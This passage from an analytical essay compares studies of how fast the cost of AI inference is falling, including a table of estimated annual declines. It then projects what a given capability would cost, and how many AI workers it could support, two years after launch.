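There may also be a limit to how short an answer can get. Greenblatt notes that a model could in principle give a numerical answer to a mathematics problem in a single token, but a software project takes at least as many tokens as a concise version of the code. A saving like the one on FrontierMath may therefore be harder to repeat on long practical tasks.

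### Why price studies disagree

Several other studies measure falling prices in more detail, with very different results. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available at the time, then estimated how quickly the cost of a given score fell among the best-value models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead built an index from 21,024 posted prices, adjusted for capability using scores on many benchmarks. Zhu also reports a third estimate, by Emberson and Roodman, of how much cheaper it has become to complete a task. Epoch AI announced a matching figure in September 2026.

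| Source | What the price is for | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | A given score on GPQA Diamond | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A given score on AIME-style problems | Same | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A given score on SWE-bench Verified | Same | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2) |
| Emberson and Roodman | Completing a task | Since 2023 | About 13-fold |
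| Zhu | A token at a given capability, average of models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold (1.1 to 2.4) |
| Zhu | A token from the cheapest model above a capability threshold | Same | 1.6- or 2.3-fold |

(The ranges are 90% intervals for Gundlach and colleagues and 95% intervals for Zhu, whose logarithmic rates appear here as multiples.)

Much of the gap comes from what the studies count, because a price per token leaves out any saving from shorter answers. In the FrontierMath example, the price per token rose, so the whole saving came from using fewer tokens. If each year the cheapest capable model's price per token falls by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3 and the number of tokens per task falls by a factor of three to five, the cost per task falls roughly 5- to 12-fold. That would make Zhu's results compatible with the faster estimates, but nobody has shown that tokens per task fall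 this quickly across the market.

Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task and found no reliable evidence of a decline, but the data were weak. The token counts covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Emberson and Roodman's data, and they came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months. Zhu says the results can't test the 13-fold estimate. Better data are needed to tell whether the cost per task is still falling.

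Zhu's monthly results cast more doubt on Epoch AI's forecast. All of the decline in the main index happened in 2025, mostly in a few months when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano appeared. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall, though the estimate is uncertain enough that a modest decline is possible. Posted prices for existing models hardly change, so customers get most of the savings by switching to new ones.

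Averages can also hide large differences between capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. This favours Epoch AI's argument, because expensive new capabilities are what need to get cheaper. But Epoch AI's warning about distilled models applies most strongly to such fast declines.

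The same study also supports Ord. The cost of reaching any given score fell, but the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, models under a fixed spending limit stopped improving much, and higher inference costs were associated with about half of the measured progress. The association was much weaker on AIME-style problems and SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL may have helped more on those two benchmarks, without directly raising inference costs. This explanation is tentative, but it fits poorly with Ord's claim that most of the benefit of RL requires longer answers.

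### From the launch to two years later

Ord's description is mostly right for the first few months after a new capability appears. Developers can run relatively few copies on tasks near the model's limit, and those who can pay the most get the best results. Ord notes that for a while almost everyone could get the same quality of AI for a dollar a day, until OpenAI began charging ten times as much for the version that used the most inference.

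Two years later, the same capability should be much cheaper, but how much cheaper depends on the estimate. Epoch AI's $50,000 job would cost $500 after two tenfold falls in price, or $2,000 after two fivefold falls. It would still cost $18,000 if its price fell only as fast as Zhu's average price per token and the number of tokens stayed the same.

A lower price doesn't always mean the same chips can run more copies. Some of the fall in prices comes from sellers accepting smaller profits, and some from newer chips. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold annual fall to better models and software, and only this part lets a company run more copies on chips it already owns. At that rate, the 10,000 workers in the invented example would grow to 90,000 after two years and take more than four years to get back to a million.

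The company would probably also buy more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity. If the company's capacity grew at that rate and software continued to improve threefold a year, it could run about 1.9 million of the same workers after two years. This figure combines estimates from different periods, and reaching it would require the company to use all its chips for a two-year-old capability. Much of the new capacity would more likely go to newer models that again need a lot of inference.

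How long customers wait for an AI capability to become as cheap as human labor depends on its initial cost. On Ord's figures, o3 cost 2.9 times as much as a person on 90-minute tasks. With prices falling five- to tenfold a year, it would take six to eight months to match the human cost. A capability that started at 100 times the human cost would take two to three years. Ord's prediction that the wait will grow therefore requires each new capability to start at a higher multiple of human cost than the last, but GPT-5 started at a lower multiple than o3.
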